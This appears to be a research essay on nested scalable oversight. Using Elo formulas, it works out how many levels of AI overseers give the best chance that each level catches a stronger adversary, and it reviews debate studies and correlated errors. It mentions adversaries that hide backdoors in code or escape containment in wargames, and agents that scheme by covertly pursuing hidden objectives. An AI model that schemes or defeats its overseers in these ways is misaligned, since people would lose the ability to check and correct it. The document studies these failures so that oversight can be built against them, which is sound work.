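The training method is a likely reason for the difference between chess and mathematics, but the evidence is indirect. Bao and colleagues had students imitate the 0.5B expert's written solutions before starting on-policy distillation. This lowered the peak by 6.6 points for the 3B student, 15.7 for the 7B student and 19.4 for the 14B student. Imitation thus does more harm as the size gap between student and expert widens, which is when shorter steps should help. On-policy distillation avoids most of this harm, so an intermediate model has less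 to improve.

The students' starting points differ as well. In the Qwen3 chess experiment, the models solved none of the puzzles before training, so they had to learn even the form of an answer from the teacher. The 14B mathematics student already solved nearly three-quarters of its problems. No study has varied the students' starting point while keeping the rest of the chain the same.

Running both training methods on both tasks, each with and without intermediate models, would separate the effect of the method from that of the task. If imitation makes wide gaps harmful, a chain should help the mathematics students when they imitate their teachers but help little in chess under on-policy distillation. Each combination would need several runs to detect effects of one or two points.

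## Choosing the number of levels in a chain of overseers

A chain of overseers passes on trust instead of a skill. A trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, if the oversight succeeds, becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and work out how many levels give it the best chance of success. A level consists of one overseer and the system it oversees, and the step size is the difference in ability between them. Adding levels makes each one easier but also adds chances to fail, because every level must succeed.

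### Ratings for overseers and adversaries

Engels and colleagues treat each level as a game between an overseer and a stronger adversary that tries to defeat the oversight. They measure skill with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If the overseer has rating O and the adversary has rating A, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

Under the Elo formula, an overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. Each 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated side's odds by ten, so an overseer 400 points behind has odds of 1 to 10, or a 9.1% chance. The formula assumes that the two ratings alone determine the chance of winning, which *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) describes as a crucial assumption of the Elo system.

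Every model in the study has a general rating and two task ratings. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The task ratings, one as overseer and one as adversary, come from games between all pairs of models, so a model with a high general rating can still have a low overseer rating.

Engels and colleagues assume that a model's task rating stays flat until the model is capable enough to play the game, then rises linearly with its general rating, and levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. They saw all three phases in a simple counting game. The slope of the rising part is the number of points the task rating gains for each additional point of general rating.

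### Success over several levels

Let g be the general gap, the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the final system. Let d be the task gap, the final system's rating as an adversary minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. In this section, n is the number of levels, not the number of samples.

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the levels are equally spaced. The first adversary is then g/n general points above the first overseer, which puts it g − g/n below the final system. Its task rating is lower than the final system's by the same amount, so it leads the overseer by

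d − g + g/n

At each later level, both players' task ratings are higher by the same amount, so this difference stays the same. All n levels must succeed, and if they are independent, the overall chance is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n)

For a general gap of 500 and a task gap of 300, this gives:

| Levels, n | Step size | Adversary's lead | Success at each level | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
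| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 125 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 100 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |

Two levels give the best overall chance of success, even though each level is more likely to fail than to succeed. Adding a third would raise each level's chance of success by 12 percentage points, but the overall chance would fall because all three levels would have to succeed.

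### The best spacing

The optimum depends on how well an overseer does against an adversary of equal general ability. In the example, the overseer's lead in that match is g − d = 200 points. Logarithms make the algebra simpler. Let c be this lead in log-odds, which means multiplying it by ln(10)/400, and let x be the step size in the same units. One unit is about 174 rating points. If q is the probability that a level fails, then

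q / (1 − q) = e^(x − c)

Treating n as continuous, the best step size follows in four stages:

1. Covering a total gap of X takes X/x levels, so the logarithm of the overall success rate is (X/x) · ln(1 − q). The best step makes −ln(1 − q)/x, the cost per unit of distance, as small as possible.
2. From the formula for q, −ln(1 − q) equals ln(1 + e^(x − c)). Its slope with respect to x is q.
3. The average cost is lowest where it equals the slope, so q = −ln(1 − q)/x.
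4. The formula for q also gives x = c + ln(q/(1 − q)). Substituting this and rearranging gives

H(q) = cq, where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

H is the entropy, in nats, of an event with probability q. It measures how uncertain the outcome is and is largest when q is one half.

The total gap X does not appear in the condition, so the best step size is the same for short and long chains. For the same reason, the preferred step under the multiplicative bound for gradual self-training did not depend on path length. A wider gap needs more levels of the same size, and the overall success rate at the optimum, 10^(−qg/400), shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

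The table gives the best continuous step and the best whole number of levels for a general gap of 1,000:

| Overseer's lead at equal general ability | Best step size | Failure per level at that step | Levels for a gap of 1,000 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | – | 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 363 | 82% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 262 | 59% | 4 | 3.4% |
| 400 | 199 | 24% | 5 | 25% |
| 800 | 176 | 2.7% | 6 | 86% |

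The overseer's lead affects the overall success rate far more than the number of levels does. With a lead of 200, three to five levels give a success rate between 3.1% and 3.4%, while doubling the lead to 400 raises it to 25%.

Engels and colleagues obtain an equation equivalent to the one in stage 3. It has no closed-form solution, so they analyse extreme cases, and the entropy condition agrees with all three of their results:

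- When the overseer's lead is very large, the best number of levels approaches g · ln(10)/400, or one level per 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 this gives 8.6, and their numerical search found nine.
- When the task gap equals the general gap, c is zero and one level is best. H(q) = 0 has no solution with q strictly between 0 and 1, so longer steps are always better.
- When the task gap grows without limit, one level is again best.

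Their numerical results suggest that one level is best whenever the adversary has the advantage at equal general ability. We can prove this for all c ≤ 0. The success rate over n levels is 1/(1 + e^(x − c))^n. Expanding the denominator gives 1 + e^(nx − nc) plus other positive terms. When c ≤ 0, this is at least 1 + e^(nx − c), the denominator for a single level across the whole gap, so a single level succeeds at least as often.

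Even a large lead does not justify a second level when the gap is small. Comparing P(2) with P(1) shows that two levels are better only if

10^(g/800) · (1 − 10^(−lead/400)) > 2

The second factor is always below 1, so the general gap must be more than 241 points.

High reliability would require a large lead. Engels and colleagues cite the American safety standard for nuclear reactors, which limits core damage to once in 10,000 reactor-years. Keeping one chain's failure rate below 1 in 10,000 over a gap of 400 points would require a lead of about 1,920 points. An overseer with that lead would lose to an equally able adversary about once in 63,000 games.

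### When the slopes differ

Overseers' lead over adversaries grows along the chain if they gain more from general ability than adversaries do, which makes later levels easier than earlier ones. If adversaries gain more, the lead shrinks and they can overtake the overseers.

For unequal slopes, Engels and colleagues found that the boundary beyond which one level is best follows the average of the two slopes. A rough calculation explains this. When an overseer is far behind, the logarithm of its chance of success falls in proportion to its deficit. Direct oversight has a deficit of d. With two levels and slopes of a for the adversary and o for the overseer, the deficits are d − ag/2 and d − og/2. Their sum is less than d only if

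d < g · (a + o)/2

A steep slope for overseers is not enough to make extra levels useful. If the adversary's slope is zero, every adversary in the chain is as skilled as the final one. The first level is then as hard as overseeing the final system directly, and further levels only add chances to fail.

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games. They then used the fitted lines to estimate the success rate at a general gap of 400, with the best number of levels:

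| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of general ability on skill | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | identify a hidden opponent in a group | both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | overseers improve, adversaries stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | detect a hidden fault in a program | adversaries improve much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | contain an AI system in a simulated company | overseers improve, adversaries stay almost level | 9.4% |

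In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of levels never falls as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two levels are best over a middle range of gaps, but at wider gaps a single level is better because the adversaries' slope is steeper.

The 51.7% success rate for debate is hardly better than guessing. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The debate experiments also used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of the four, neither side's skill changed much with general ability.

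All four figures are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 and no two were 400 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines do not level off beyond this range. On 22 November 2026, the highest text rating listed by Arena (2026) was 1,527, which is 150 points above the strongest model tested. Ratings from different dates may not be exactly comparable.

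### Whether the rating gap determines success

Engels and colleagues tested only single levels, and no experiment published since appears to have tested several in a row. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is also no documented case of frontier AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence about single levels of debate.

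Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose answers to code and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether they were correct. In debate, a second copy of the strong model could criticise the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued. The gain is the increase in the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers:

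| Strong model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, yet debate clearly helped only one of them. With a simpler prompt, the gain for that pair was 7.3 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The results measure the benefit of adding a critic, not the overall success rate in the Elo formula, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But they suggest that a gap in general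 ability does not reliably predict how well a particular overseer will do.

It may also matter whether each overseer is a person or an AI system. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and AI models as judges of debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges that had not been given a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. If people oversee the first level and AI systems oversee the rest, success at the first level may be weak evidence of success at the others.

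### Independent levels

Multiplying the success rates assumes that the levels are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies in real oversight could compound errors or reduce them.

Shared failures are usually bad for safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where any one that works is enough to prevent an accident. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together.

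A chain of overseers is the opposite case, because it needs every level to succeed. If each of ten levels has a 10% failure rate, all ten would succeed 35% of the time if their failures were independent, and 90% of the time if they always failed together. In the example with a gap of 500, perfect correlation would raise the success rate of three levels from 16.4% to 54.8%. Multiplying the levels' success rates therefore underestimates the chain's success rate when failures are positively correlated, provided that the rate for each level is right.

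Shared errors within a level are more worrying, because an overseer may have the same blind spots as the system it oversees. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three developers and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Choosing an overseer from another developer may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Both results give a reason to expect lower success when overseer and adversary have similar training, although neither measures oversight of an adversary.

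People cannot correct for such errors by reading only the reports passed back down the chain. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each judge in a stack sees only the previous judge's output, later judges have no finer information than earlier ones. The proof does not cover an overseer that examines the next system directly.

### Equal spacing

With equal slopes, equal steps are best for any fixed number of levels, because −ln(1 − q) rises faster and faster as a step gets longer. Moderate differences in step length matter little. In the two-level example, steps of 250 and 250 give 18.4%, steps of 150 and 350 give 17.0%, and steps of 100 and 400 give 15.4%, which is about the same as direct oversight. With unequal slopes, the best steps are generally unequal.

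Steps of equal size in general rating may also differ in difficulty. On Arena's November 2026 list, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated one point above Claude Fable 5.2, which was released about nine months after it. A rating based on everyday chat may not reflect differences that matter for oversight.

### Full trust after one success

The model treats a system as completely trustworthy once its overseer has won. A win is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than the model assumes, especially in debate, where a judge can win by guessing.

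Suppose that a system which passes is actually fit to oversee the next one with probability t. A chain of n levels has n − 1 such handovers, so its success rate becomes P(n) · t^(n − 1). In the example with a gap of 500, two levels are then better than one only if t is above 82%. For a gap of 1,000 and a lead of 400, a t of 90% reduces the best number of levels from five to four and the success rate from 25% to 18%. The spacing condition becomes

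H(q) − ln t = cq

The added term makes the best steps longer. If t is no more than e^(−c), there is no solution and a single level is best.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The hope is that small capability gaps keep each assessment within the current generation's ability. Assessors must estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that agent will do the same kind of research, they must also estimate whether others can evaluate its work well enough to assess the generation after it, which may not be the case even if the agent is not scheming.

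They also distinguish between failing to align the next agent and wrongly believing that it is aligned. Developers who know about a failure can stop, or try again with a smaller step. The success formula doesn't account for second attempts, so it may underestimate the chance of success when people detect failures. Undetected errors are the greater danger in a chain, because the next assessment starts from a false result. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors can occur even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. For example, ten studies may all support the same conclusion because they share one mistaken assumption.

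Trust can be partial. With filtered labels, the final student in the chess chain of Uzunoğlu and colleagues even outperformed one trained on the same budget of correct labels. A chain of overseers could likewise use each system's judgments only on tasks where people can check them, but its later levels matter most for tasks that people cannot check.
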